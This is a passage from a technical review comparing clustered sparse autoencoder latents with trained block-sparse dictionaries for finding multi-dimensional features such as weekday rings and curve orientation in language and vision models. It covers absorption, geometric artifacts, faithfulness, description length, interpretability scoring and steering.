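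| 240 | 21.5% | 23.1% | 45.7% | 54.3% |

On concept families, SASA had the lowest absorption at every setting. On first letters, the two methods were close at 60 and 240, and SASA was clearly better only at 120. That difference makes sense if blocks help mainly with features that have several dimensions, since there is no obvious reason for a single letter to need more than one.

The scoring also contributes to the difference. In the first-letter test, the researchers scored each coordinate of a block separately. For the families, they scored the whole block, which avoids the arbitrary choice of axes but gives each unit six directions, compared with one for an SAE latent. If a "Sunday" direction and a general "weekday" direction are in the same block, neither can absorb anything from the other. The same would be true of two latents in a post hoc cluster scored as one unit. The family results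 therefore show that larger units suffer less from absorption than single latents, but not that the larger units have to be trained together.

SASA's results get worse as more blocks fire. At 240 active numbers, its mean absorption on concept families reached 45.7%, while full absorption was only 0.8%. This means the main blocks rarely failed to fire, but other blocks supplied much of the feature alongside them. This would be expected if several blocks share a family. It also fits Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic experiments, in which allowing more blocks to fire caused more splitting, but neither study tested this explanation in GPT-2.

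In Mistral 7B, SASA's mean absorption on first letters was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for the SAE from Engels and colleagues, and its full absorption was 4.4%, compared with 17.0%. However, the SAE again had 285 active latents, while SASA had 80 active coordinates. In GPT-2, the BatchTopK SAE's absorption rose from 9.1% to 32.4% when the number of active latents increased from 60 to 240, so absorption for a Mistral SAE with 80 active latents might have been considerably lower than 66.1%.

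### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that researchers have studied neuron by neuron. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a family of curve-detecting neurons in its early layers. Each neuron responds to curves facing a particular way, and together they span 360 degrees, with gaps. In 2024 Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the model and found latents that fill most of those gaps. Fel and colleagues tested their block-sparse featurizers on this family because earlier work had established what a good method should find.

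The researchers showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation. Individual neurons and individual SAE latents each fired for a limited range of orientations. One block from a Grassmannian featurizer fired at all orientations, and its contribution traced a single closed curve. The researchers gave the block 16 directions, far more than a circle needs, to see how many it would use.

To describe the closed curve, they split it into Fourier modes. If m(θ) is the block's contribution for a curve at orientation θ, then

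m(θ) = m̄ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), summed over ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m̄ is the average contribution, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed vectors. Each pair of vectors spans a plane, and the curve's projection onto that plane goes around ω times as θ makes one full turn. The first mode alone would give an ellipse or circle, with a different point for each orientation. The second mode repeats every 180 degrees, so it gives the shapes "(" and ")" the same point. The third repeats every 120 degrees.

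The first three modes carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first therefore matches the expected circle, and the others bend it into further dimensions. Orientation thus has an intrinsic dimension of one but a much larger spanning dimension. If each mode traces a circle in its own perpendicular plane, a block of two directions could hold at most 59% of the variance and a block of four about 77%, while all three modes would need six directions.

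Chris Olah and colleagues had earlier noticed that some families of curve-detecting neurons respond the same way when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees. To explain this, Fel and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be responding to the second mode.

Any closed curve can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so finding some variance in the second and third isn't surprising by itself. The researchers therefore ran a matched noise test. They took the block's input at 1,800 orientations and kept only its first mode. They replaced everything else, which made up 56% of the input variance, with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same trained block. The table shows how the variance was distributed:

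| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode only, no noise | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First mode plus matched noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The real second and third modes were 470 and 314 times as strong as those the noise produced. Because the block fires at every orientation, its output is a linear function of its input. A linear function can't create modes that the input lacks, so the higher modes must come from the network.

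This test is easy to pass, though. Random noise spreads its energy evenly over hundreds of modes, so each one gets very little, and any smooth departure from a perfect circle would easily exceed that. The test can't distinguish a network that encodes orientation in Fourier modes from one that has a ring of detectors with limited ranges. If the detectors are evenly spaced and each one's response falls linearly from its peak to zero at 60 degrees on either side, their joint response has about 55%, 31% and 11% of its variance in the first three modes, which is fairly close to the measured values. The neurons that Cammarata and colleagues described are roughly such a ring. The block and the neurons may therefore be equally correct descriptions of the same curve, in which case the block's advantage is that it puts the whole curve in one place.

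The first two rows also show that the block made the curve rounder than it really is. Relative to the first mode, the second and third modes were only about half as strong in the block's contribution as in the network's own response. The block still reproduced the order of the orientations and the general form of the curve.

Fel and colleagues don't report how much of the response to curves the dictionary's other blocks accounted for, and they didn't group the SAE latents before comparing them with the block. Grouping might have at least partly worked, since the map in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* had already put InceptionV1's curve latents in a meaningful order.

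### Controlled images in newer vision models

The same approach works for any property an experimenter can control in an image. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They then took a featurizer trained on DINOv3, with three directions in each block, and searched for blocks whose contributions changed with the lighting in the same way for every object. One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another tracked the amount of shadow. The length of the first block's contribution closely followed the true brightness as the sun moved around the object, at every height of the sun.

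This is good evidence that the block represents light rather than a particular object, but weaker evidence about geometry. The block's length tracked brightness, which is a single number, so an ordinary latent could do the same through its firing strength. The researchers say an SAE would split lighting into many directions for different regions and intensities, but they report no SAE measurements on these images. They also used the known lighting to choose the blocks from among thousands, so the test shows that suitable blocks exist, but not that someone without labels would notice them.

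Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a similar test on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They made synthetic images that varied in colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape, and found blocks dedicated to each property. But most features in both models were spread over several blocks. They describe these experiments in a few lines, without figures, so the extent of the splitting is unknown.

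The two findings are compatible because a block can respond only to orientation without containing everything the network represents about orientation. Block size may explain part of the difference from InceptionV1, where a single block of 16 directions covered the whole family of curves. Jerpelea and Ananthram used blocks of three. If DINOv3 represents orientation with several Fourier modes, as InceptionV1 does, a block of three couldn't contain them all, and orientation would be split across blocks however well training worked. Jerpelea and Ananthram also let 64 blocks fire on each activation. If fewer features than that are usually present, the spare blocks would make splitting more likely, as they did in the synthetic tests.

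They had less success with grouping. Their attempts on vision models failed with both correlations and Ising-style couplings. They tried several kinds of dictionary, including Matryoshka SAEs and archetypal SAEs, a variant meant to vary less between training runs. This is only weak evidence against grouping, because they don't say which manifolds they looked for, how they fitted the couplings or what counted as success.

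None of these four studies scored trained blocks against post hoc clusters on the same real activations. The months in Mistral 7B would be a convenient place to start, because at layer 8 an existing SAE has a cluster that contains the ring of months and an existing block dictionary has a block that contains it. A researcher could run the same new sentences through both and measure how much of the variation between months the cluster and the block each reproduce.

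## Telling real geometry from the method's assumptions

A plot of a cluster or block shows activations that a method has already selected and filtered, so part of the shape may come from the method. Blocks constrain the shape fairly little. A two-dimensional block can contribute any point in its plane, and nothing in its decoder favours a ring over a disc or a cross. A latent that stored only an angle θ and always added cos θ · u + sin θ · v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, would constrain it much more. Its outputs would lie on a circle whatever the data. For example, an activation at (0.2, 0.1) in that plane would come out at (0.89, 0.45).

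| | Grouping ordinary latents | Training blocks | A latent built as a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How features combine | By addition | By addition | By addition |
| Size of a feature | Depends on the clustering | At most b dimensions | Exactly two dimensions |
| Shape of a feature | Whatever its latents trace | Anything inside a flat subspace | A circle |
| What identifies a feature | Links between pairs of latents | Directions that work well as one unit | An angle |

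Grouping also usually assumes that each latent belongs to one cluster. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* questions this even for latents that represent one clear concept. The weekdays vary along more axes than the two that form the circle, so a Tuesday latent might belong to several manifolds. It is unclear whether a dictionary should duplicate that latent or share it between them.

### The encoder's own bias

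Grouping also inherits assumptions from the SAE. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every encoder finds some arrangements of concepts more easily than others. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A Top-k latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which divides the space roughly by angle. Top-k also uses the same number of latents for every input, as if all concepts had the same dimension.

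They tested this on clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and others far away. They scored latents by F1, which combines how many of a concept's points a latent detects with how rarely it fires on others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a distant cluster but no more than 0.5 on one near the origin, which no single flat boundary could separate from the other clusters. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. Top-k autoencoders explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

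Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE whose latents respond to distance from learned reference points, and it scored 1 on both the near and the distant cluster. This SAE assumes that distance separates concepts, so they don't present it as the best SAE in general.

This matters for grouping because a latent that can't isolate its concept also fires on other concepts, and those extra firings enter the statistics used to group latents. When many latents were active, ReLU and JumpReLU latents for different synthetic clusters fired together. On the vision model DINOv2, latents for different image classes fired together in every SAE tested, although some of that may reflect features the classes really share, such as backgrounds. Each synthetic point belonged to only one concept, so the synthetic tests don't show how serious the problem is when activations are sums of several concepts.

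The bias also appears in the weekday example. Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around Llama's weekday activations by which latent fired most strongly. Top-k SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries. The activations were the same, so the difference came from the SAEs.

The same argument applies to a Top-k block featurizer, which also uses the same number of units on every token and decides whether a feature is present from the length of a projection. In the Grassmannian version, which has no offsets, an activation x and its opposite −x have projections of the same length onto every block. A network may store two unrelated features in opposite directions, an arrangement that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) calls antipodal superposition. A ReLU SAE can give each feature its own latent, but a Grassmannian block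 that contains the line along which both features lie responds to both, and a plot of its contributions could look like a single scale running from one feature to the other.

### One feature or several

Engels and colleagues proposed two measures to distinguish a multi-dimensional feature from several correlated one-dimensional ones. Both start from f, the feature's coordinates on the inputs where it is active.

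The separability index looks for a way to split f into independent parts. Rotate the axes, divide the coordinates into two parts a and b, and compute their mutual information I(a; b), the number of bits that knowing one part reveals about the other. The index is the smallest value over all rotations:

S = min I(a; b)

Suppose a network places the four seasons at the corners of a square and all four are equally common. With axes parallel to the sides, a season's horizontal position doesn't help predict its vertical position, so the mutual information between the two coordinates is zero. Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises it to 1 bit. The index S takes the minimum over rotations, so it is zero and the square counts as two independent binary features. For seven equally common weekdays at the corners of a regular heptagon, no rotation gives less than 1.95 bits, so the heptagon is irreducible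 under this definition, even though both shapes look like rings in a plot.

The mixture index looks for parts that are never active together. It is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow, straight band:

M = max P(|v · f + c| < ε√E[(v · f + c)²])

The maximum is over the band's direction v and offset c, and ε sets the band's width relative to the spread of the data. Engels and colleagues used ε = 0.1. Suppose half the points represent poodles and lie along one axis, while the other half represent beagles and lie along another, all at varying strengths. A band along the poodle axis contains every poodle point, so M is at least 0.5. On the heptagon, a band of the same width can contain at most two of the seven days, so M is about 0.29. A multi-dimensional feature should have a high S and a low M.

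They scored all 1,000 of their GPT-2 clusters on planes of neighbouring principal components and ranked them by (1 − M)S. The clusters for weekdays, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th, so inspecting only the top 28 would have found all three circles. It is unclear what the other 25 contain. A different way of combining the two scores dropped the months to 105th.

The indices don't fully settle the question about correlated features. If two correlated features follow a joint normal distribution, rotating the axes to the principal components makes them independent. S is then correctly zero, but the components are blends of the original features. If two unrelated scales are each either high or low and agree 75% of the time, no rotation makes them independent, and S is 0.19 bits. Strictly, this pair is irreducible, but its score is far below the heptagon's, so in practice the answer depends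 on the threshold a researcher chooses.

More fundamentally, both indices describe how often values occur in text, while the question is partly how the network uses them. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions, in which a representation is reducible if processing its parts separately leaves the model's output unchanged. They didn't adopt it as their main definition because it requires choosing a set of prompts in advance, which rules out searching for unknown features.

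### How each route can invent a shape

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish between latents that fire together because they represent the same manifold and those that do so because their concepts share contexts. The Ising model removes indirect links, but its couplings, positive or negative, don't show why a direct link exists. For example, if four latents for Python code, Hungarian poetry, chess notation and recipes fire as often as the four latents that tile a circle, and coincide as rarely, their couplings are the same. Louvain clustering uses the size of a coupling, so it could put all four in one cluster.

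Decoder directions are a poor guide to which latents belong together, but they help show whether a cluster's geometry is real. If 32 latents tile a circle, two principal components capture their combined contributions. If 32 unrelated latents have nearly perpendicular directions and fire one at a time, it takes about 31. This check is weaker for small clusters. Four unrelated latents of equal strength form a tetrahedron, which can look like a square when plotted on two components, so a researcher could mistake it for a small ring.

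A block can also produce a ring from two unrelated features. Suppose the features in a two-dimensional block follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Their joint distribution is a round cloud, densest in the middle. But the block fires only when its code is long enough. If the cut-off is a length of 2, the block fires on 13.5% of these points, and 90% of those have lengths between 2 and 2.9. A plot of the block's contributions then shows a ring with an empty centre.

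The separability index would not expose this ring, because the selection makes the coordinates dependent. Among the remaining points, when a is near zero, b must be near or beyond ±2. The actual cut-off varies with the competing blocks, so the hole's edge would be less sharp. The group lasso featurizer largely avoids the problem because it subtracts the threshold from the length, which moves the surviving points back towards the centre. Clusters of JumpReLU latents can have a similar hole, since those latents also jump from zero to a sizeable value.

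A ring is stronger evidence of real geometry when the values of one concept run around it in order, as the months do in Mistral 7B. If the method had made the ring by hollowing out a cloud of unrelated features, there would be no reason for January to sit next to February.

### Group 1473

The clearest example of an ambiguous case in a language model is a six-dimensional block in GPT-2 where days, months, years and seasons occupy separate regions. Dalili and Mahdavi call it Group 1473 and interpret it as a sign that one block can represent related values while keeping them distinct.

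It could also be a merger of separate features. Six dimensions have room for a ring of days, a ring of months and a line of years, with one dimension to spare. A single token rarely names both a day and a month, so these features would rarely compete for the same block. Training can even favor combining them, because that frees another block for something else. A plot would show separate regions in either case.

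Some details weakly favour the merger. The five contexts with the highest activations all centre on the name of a weekday, which suggests that the block responds more to weekdays than to the rest of the calendar. In Mistral 7B, where the blocks have eight directions, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the best detector of months and the best detector of weekdays were different blocks. Adding the month block's average contribution to sentences about weekdays raised the probability of a month name from 0.6% to 56.8%, but that of a weekday name only from 5.0% to 8.7%. So Mistral's months and weekdays are at least partly separate. GPT-2 may differ, or its dictionary may have divided the calendar differently.

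The published circular view of Group 1473 adds little evidence that the months lie on a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi drew it by fitting a linear projection that moves the averages for the twelve months towards evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates and twelve points, such a fit would reproduce about half of the target's variance even if the months were placed at random. The seasons in that view are averages of their months, so their positions aren't separate evidence.

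A direct test would remove only the directions along which the days vary and check whether the model can still distinguish months. If it can, the block probably holds separate features for days and months. If the model gets worse at distinguishing both days and months, the two share coordinates, which would support a common calendar feature.

### How many dimensions a block uses

If blocks filled whatever space they received, their size would reveal nothing about the network. Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3 by allowing blocks of up to 16 dimensions and measuring the stable rank of their codes. With singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the stable rank is

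(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The effective number of directions a block uses is 1 if it uses a single direction and 2 if it uses two equally, as for a circle. The average settled between two and four, near three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. This is good evidence that the typical DINOv3 block doesn't fill its spare dimensions with unrelated features. The researchers suggest that the number may reflect the visual and spatial tasks DINOv3 serves, so it may not apply to language models.

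A block with a stable rank of three may need more than three dimensions, because weaker directions add little to the stable rank. If each Fourier mode of the curve block in InceptionV1 traces a circle in its own plane, the first three modes need six directions, but the block's stable rank would be only about 3.4 because the first mode dominates. Cutting such a block to three dimensions would lose nearly a third of the variance. Stable rank also can't distinguish one curved feature in three dimensions from three straight features of equal strength.

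Dalili and Mahdavi instead measured the effective rank of the matrix that maps an activation to a block's contribution. They defined it as the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up 90% of the total. Their synthetic data had 128 features of one to eight dimensions, with eight present at a time, and the dictionary had 128 blocks of ten directions each.

| | Blocks matched to one-dimensional features | Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features | Total variance explained |
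|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear-norm penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| With the penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, a block's weights are almost useless for estimating the dimension of its feature. The spare directions probably pick up leftovers from other features. With the penalty, the ranks differ clearly and reconstruction gets only slightly worse, but a block for a straight line still appears to have about four dimensions. A researcher could use these ranks to compare blocks but not to determine the dimension of a feature. The ranks also can't be compared with the DINOv3 numbers, because a block's weights can pass seven directions while its actual contributions lie mostly along one.

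Choosing the size by mixing blocks of different widths might seem better, but it failed when Jerpelea and Ananthram tried it.

### Axes inside a block

Even a correctly sized block has no natural coordinates, since rotating its axes changes neither what it contributes nor when it fires. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide interpretable coordinates within it, and that they often rely on manual inspection.

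The principal components that Fel and colleagues use depend on the data, though not on the axes learned in training. If a block's data contain far more winter months than summer ones, the components change even though the network hasn't. On an evenly sampled circle, both components have the same variance, so small sampling differences determine their directions. Rotation doesn't change distances or the order of points around a ring, so these are safer to interpret than either axis.

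Fitting axes to labels makes the coordinates easier to read, but it can also create the pattern the researcher hoped to find, as the calendar fit for Group 1473 illustrates.

### Checks that work for both routes

Null data can show how much structure a method produces by itself. For a block, a researcher could pass random activations with the same covariance as the real ones through the trained dictionary and plot the result. If a ring still appears, selection probably produced it. The noise test on the InceptionV1 curve block is a version of this check. For a Top-k SAE, the researcher could generate random codes in which each latent fires at its usual frequency and exactly k latents fire on every token. Any couplings between latents in those codes come from the limit on firing. Shuffling the labels before fitting a projection tests the fit in the same way.

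A researcher can test whether a shape predicts anything by holding out some values. For example, they could fit the calendar projection on nine months and check whether the other three fall in the correct positions. If the block only packed unrelated features together, there would be no reason to expect this. Testing the same months in new sentences is less strict, because it shows only that the positions are stable.

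Interventions test whether the network uses what a method has found. Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They replaced the activation's position on the weekday circle with that of another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer. When they moved the point around the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on its angle.

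They repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents. They subtracted the score of the intended new answer from that of the original answer, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the cluster's plane reached −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the task. With the same two planes at layer 6, the cluster's plane reached −2.32 and the fitted one had almost no effect. This is the best evidence that grouping can recover a plane that the model uses. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a shape can be present without supporting this kind of calculation.

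Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on blocks in Mistral with unusually careful controls. Their prompts repeated a sentence but stopped before the second mention of the day or month, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They removed the selected block's subspace from the activation at the first "Monday". The total probability of weekday names fell from 90.0% to 45.2%, and the total for month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9% in the matching test. As controls, they removed a random subspace, the next-best block for the same concept, or the block for the other concept. Each of these removals lowered the probability by less than two percentage points.

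These blocks clearly matter, but the test measures whether a weekday or month is present, not where it lies on a ring. The remaining 41% for months also suggests that the block doesn't hold all the information about the month. When an unrelated noun replaced the month, the model gave month names only 5.6%, so the rest of the sentence can't account for the 41% by itself. Other directions may also carry the month, or the model may already have copied it to later tokens.

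A good geometric match does not replace such tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that up to 77% of the features a poor SAE had recovered by correlation were causally inert, compared with 9% for an excellent SAE. Some inert matches had a cosine of about 1. Some features were impossible to monitor through their latent but easy to steer with it, so the results also depended on the kind of test. A researcher who finds a ring should therefore test both whether the right value can be read from the cluster or block and whether changing that value changes the output.

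## What each route costs in accuracy, readability and compute

A dictionary can be accurate in two senses. It is faithful to the activations if its reconstruction x̂ is close to the original activation x, and faithful to behaviour if the network gives nearly the same outputs when a researcher replaces x with x̂. A dictionary can be accurate in one sense but not the other because later layers depend heavily on some directions and don't depend on others. An error of the same length may therefore have no effect on the output along one direction but change the predicted next word along another.

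Grouping affects neither kind of faithfulness, because it only rearranges the sum that the decoder computes, and the clusters' contributions still add up to the same x̂. A single cluster may still reconstruct its feature badly. For example, if the algorithm puts the Tuesday latent into a cluster about meetings, the weekday cluster is missing Tuesday. Grouping also can't correct the SAE's own errors. The BatchTopK SAE in which Bhalla and colleagues found their clusters explains only 85.8% of the variance in Llama's activations.

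Blocks change the reconstruction itself, so their accuracy has to be measured afresh.

### Predicting the next token in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi measured faithfulness to behaviour with a cross-entropy score. Cross-entropy is a language model's average loss when it predicts the next token. They replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions and computed

score = (L₀ − L_rec) / (L₀ − L_orig)

L_orig is the loss with the original activations, L_rec the loss with the reconstructions, and L₀ the loss with the activations set to zero. In the matched comparison, with 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active numbers per token, SASA scored 98.7% and the ordinary SAEs scored 99.6% to 99.7%. SASA's shortfall from 100% was therefore three to four times as large. If zeroing the layer raised the loss from 3.5 to 10, for example, SASA's reconstructions would add 0.085 to the loss and the best SAE's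 would add about 0.02.

A second set of dictionaries, with 12,288 directions each, shows how the gap depends on the number of active coordinates and on block size:

| Active numbers per token | Top-k SAE | SASA, blocks of two | SASA, blocks of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98.7% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| 60 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| 120 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| 240 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

With blocks of six, SASA needs about four times as many active numbers as the SAE to reach a similar score. But SASA's 240 numbers belong to 40 blocks, which do about as well as 60 SAE latents, so SASA loses no accuracy when measured by the number of units a person has to look at.

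The gap is most likely because an SAE can use its 120 numbers on any latents, while SASA has to use them in groups of six, even for features that need only one. Blocks of two close between a third and three fifths of the gap, which fits this explanation. The nuclear-norm penalty probably also contributes, since it shrinks each block's output. Training differed slightly too, as SASA had normalised inputs and a gradual increase in learning rate at the start, and the SAEs had neither.

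In Mistral 7B, by contrast, SASA did better than the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained. It explained 98.6% of the variance, compared with 96.7% for the SAE, and had a cross-entropy score of 95.1%, compared with 94.1%. It also used a smaller dictionary and far fewer active numbers. But that SAE is of the older ReLU type, whose penalty shrinks every latent that fires. In GPT-2, a published ReLU SAE with 60 active latents scored only 98.0%, well below the 99.2% of the smaller Top-k SAE, so the Mistral result probably has more to do with the weakness of the old SAE than with blocks. The two kinds of faithfulness also improved by different amounts in Mistral. SASA left less than half as much variance unexplained as the SAE, but its shortfall in cross-entropy was only about a sixth smaller.

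### How much accuracy a task needs

Fel and colleagues tried to find how much error the activations of the vision model DINOv3 can contain before they lose information that tasks depend on. They rounded the activations more and more coarsely and gave them to linear probes trained on the clean activations. Image classification and segmentation (labelling each region of an image) hardly suffered until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They treat these values as the R² a dictionary must reach to be useful for each task.

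The floors may be too lenient for a dictionary. Rounding spreads small errors over every coordinate, whereas a dictionary can miss a whole feature, and a task that depends on that feature could fail even at an R² of 0.8. Fel and colleagues also ran a more direct test by training new probes on the dictionaries' codes. These probes did better than probes on the raw activations at classification and nearly matched them at segmentation and depth.

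### Description length

Because accuracy alone always favours larger blocks, Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries by description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit an activation to within a chosen error. It has four parts:

- the names of the blocks that fire
- the coordinates inside those blocks
- the residual, meaning whatever the blocks leave unexplained
- a share of the cost of the dictionary, spread over all the activations it serves

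Specifying which k of G units fire takes log₂(G choose k) bits. For the matched GPT-2 dictionaries, that is about 1,090 bits for 120 of 24,576 latents and about 179 bits for 20 of SASA's 4,096 blocks. Each latent or block takes about nine bits to identify, so SASA saves bits because it uses a sixth as many units. Both dictionaries also require 120 numbers to be encoded. SASA's numbers can be negative, so their signs use up to 120 of the 911 bits saved.

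A coordinate with variance v takes about ½ log₂(1 + v/δ) bits to transmit, where δ is the error allowed. A coordinate with variance 15δ takes two bits, and one with variance 0.1δ takes 0.07, so spare coordinates that barely vary add almost nothing to the total. The same formula applies to the residual. Larger blocks leave less residual but have more coordinates to transmit, so the total is lowest at some block size.

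With the error set at the 0.8 floor, the Grassmannian featurizer gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and these were shorter than descriptions with single directions at every dictionary size and number of firing blocks tested. Results were similar for the other two featurizers and under stricter error limits, though the vanilla featurizer's best block size ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Description length changed little near the best block size, and Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

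The comparison favors the block dictionary because it matches blocks to SAE latents one for one, both in total and in how many fire. A dictionary with 8,192 blocks of four directions and 16 blocks firing has 32,768 directions and 64 active numbers. The corresponding SAE has 8,192 directions and 16 active numbers, so it is bound to leave a larger residual.

A comparison at equal accuracy can come out differently. On GPT-2, 60 latents out of 12,288 and 40 SASA blocks out of 2,048 have nearly the same cross-entropy score. By a rough calculation, identifying the active latents takes 543 bits and identifying the active blocks takes 280, but the blocks require 240 numbers, compared with 60 for the latents. Ignoring the residual, SASA's description is shorter only if each number takes less than about 1.5 bits on average. That is possible if most coordinates in a block hardly vary, but it isn't guaranteed.

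Grouping latents could also shorten an SAE's description of an activation. The formula for the bits needed to name latents is based on every set being equally likely, but latents in a cluster have related firing patterns. Once one latent in a cluster of 20 has fired, naming another from the same cluster takes 4.3 bits instead of nine. Fel and colleagues compared blocks with ungrouped latents, so their result doesn't show that blocks describe activations more compactly than clusters do.

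### Describing a unit in words

Researchers often label units automatically. In the AutoInterp test that Dalili and Mahdavi used, a language model reads passages on which a unit fires, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict which new passages will make the unit fire. They tested 1,000 units from each GPT-2 dictionary. The ordinary SAEs scored 86.3% to 88.4%, and SASA scored 83.2%.

A block is harder to describe in one sentence because it can respond to several related things. One GPT-2 block, Group 1711, has separate regions for names of sports (such as football and hockey), championships (such as the Super Bowl and the World Cup) and awards (such as the Heisman Trophy). Its automatic label was "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", which would lead a reader to expect no response to the word "hockey". A latent that fires only on names of awards would be easier to label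 correctly.

The score also uses only the length of a block's contribution, so a block gets no credit for position. It doesn't count the work of assembling a feature from latents either. Even if seven latents, one for each day of the week, all had excellent labels, a reader would still have to discover that they belong together and in what order. A cluster of latents scored as one unit would probably lose points for the same reason as a block, but Dalili and Mahdavi scored only individual latents.

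Images make a block's two kinds of information easier to show. Fel and colleagues drew one map of where a block fires and another that uses colour to show the position inside the block. In one block for arches, the colour changes smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. They also generated images to match chosen points in a block, and in one block the images changed from leafy cabbage to cauliflower as the point moved.

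Two measurements support the impression that blocks are readable in DINOv3. The researchers looked for the single unit that best detected each ImageNet class, and blocks did better than single latents at every number of firing units. Blocks also fired over more continuous areas of an image. With 64 units firing, the maps for blocks of four were about five times smoother than those for single directions. Some of the advantage in detecting classes comes from the scoring, which used class labels to fit the best direction inside each block, while a single latent has only one direction. A cluster of latents could have benefited from the same fitting.

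### Changing the model's output

A readable unit is more useful if a researcher can also use it to change what the model does. Removing the month block from Mistral's activations roughly halved the probability of month names, while the controls had little effect. One control subtracted a random vector of the same length as the removed part, and the probability stayed at 86.2%, so the size of the change can't explain the drop.

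Dalili and Mahdavi also tried adding a concept. They averaged the month block's contributions over month names in four sentence templates to obtain a steering vector. In twelve other templates, they replaced the month with an unrelated noun, such as "guitar", and added the vector to the activation at that word, multiplied by a scale α. They did the same for weekdays. The controls were the next-best block for the same concept, the block for the other concept and a random direction, all with vectors of the same length. The table gives the total probability of month or weekday names as the next word, with the strongest of the three controls in each case:

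| Scale α | Months, selected block | Months, strongest control | Weekdays, selected block | Weekdays, strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 7.2% | 80.1% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 15.3% | 81.7% | 15.5% |

The selected blocks clearly control whether the model names a month or a weekday. But the experiment doesn't use the ring, because averaging over all twelve months cancels whatever varies around it and leaves only the single direction the months share. An ordinary latent for months in general, or the average contribution of a cluster, might work as well. Dalili and Mahdavi didn't include either, so we don't know how the two routes compare for this purpose.

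Steering along a curve requires moving from one value to the next. To do this for temperature in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues divided the range into bins and averaged the activations in each. They then took a prompt from the middle of the range, moved its activations along the straight lines between neighbouring averages, and tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning".

Short steps between neighbours keep the activation close to the curve. On an idealised weekday circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint of a line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any weekday.

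In this experiment, Bhalla and colleagues calculated the averages from labelled sentences and worked with the principal components of the raw activations, without using clusters or blocks. For a concept that a researcher can already name and vary, this takes much less compute than either route. The two routes are mainly worth using to find features nobody has labelled.

Fel and colleagues used blocks to steer Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. They prompted it for a pretzel and held one 16-dimensional block at a chosen value during four steps of generation. Different values gave pretzels with different twists. In a follow-up, they fitted a flexible grid to the cloud of points inside a block and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring images of hats had similar brims and crowns, although the grid's two axes had no simple meaning. The researchers argue that staying where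 real activations are dense keeps the images natural, but they support this with examples and don't measure image quality or compare the results to those from steering with a cluster of latents.

### Reusing an SAE or training a new dictionary

Even when grouping can reuse a published SAE, estimating the links between its latents takes memory and compute. Storing one number for each of the 537 million pairs among 32,768 latents takes about two gigabytes. Counting which pairs fire together takes little compute, however. With 64 latents active, each token adds 2,016 pairs to the counts, while Llama 3.1 8B performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to process the token.

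Fitting an Ising model takes more compute because each step of the fit predicts every latent from all the others. A program that uses sparsity would need about 64 × 32,768, or two million, additions per token to make these predictions, and about as many again to update the couplings. Encoding one token with the SAE takes 4,096 × 32,768, or 134 million, multiplications. By this rough count, a hundred steps of fitting would take about as much arithmetic as encoding the same tokens three times. Memory could be a greater obstacle, since the optimiser stores several past versions of all 537 million couplings.

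In block training, running the network that supplies the activations takes the most compute. Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing Mistral 7B's activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as SASA's own training passes over them. However, they ran all 32 of Mistral's layers, and only the first eight are needed to get layer 8's activations. Stopping there would reduce the ratio to roughly six.

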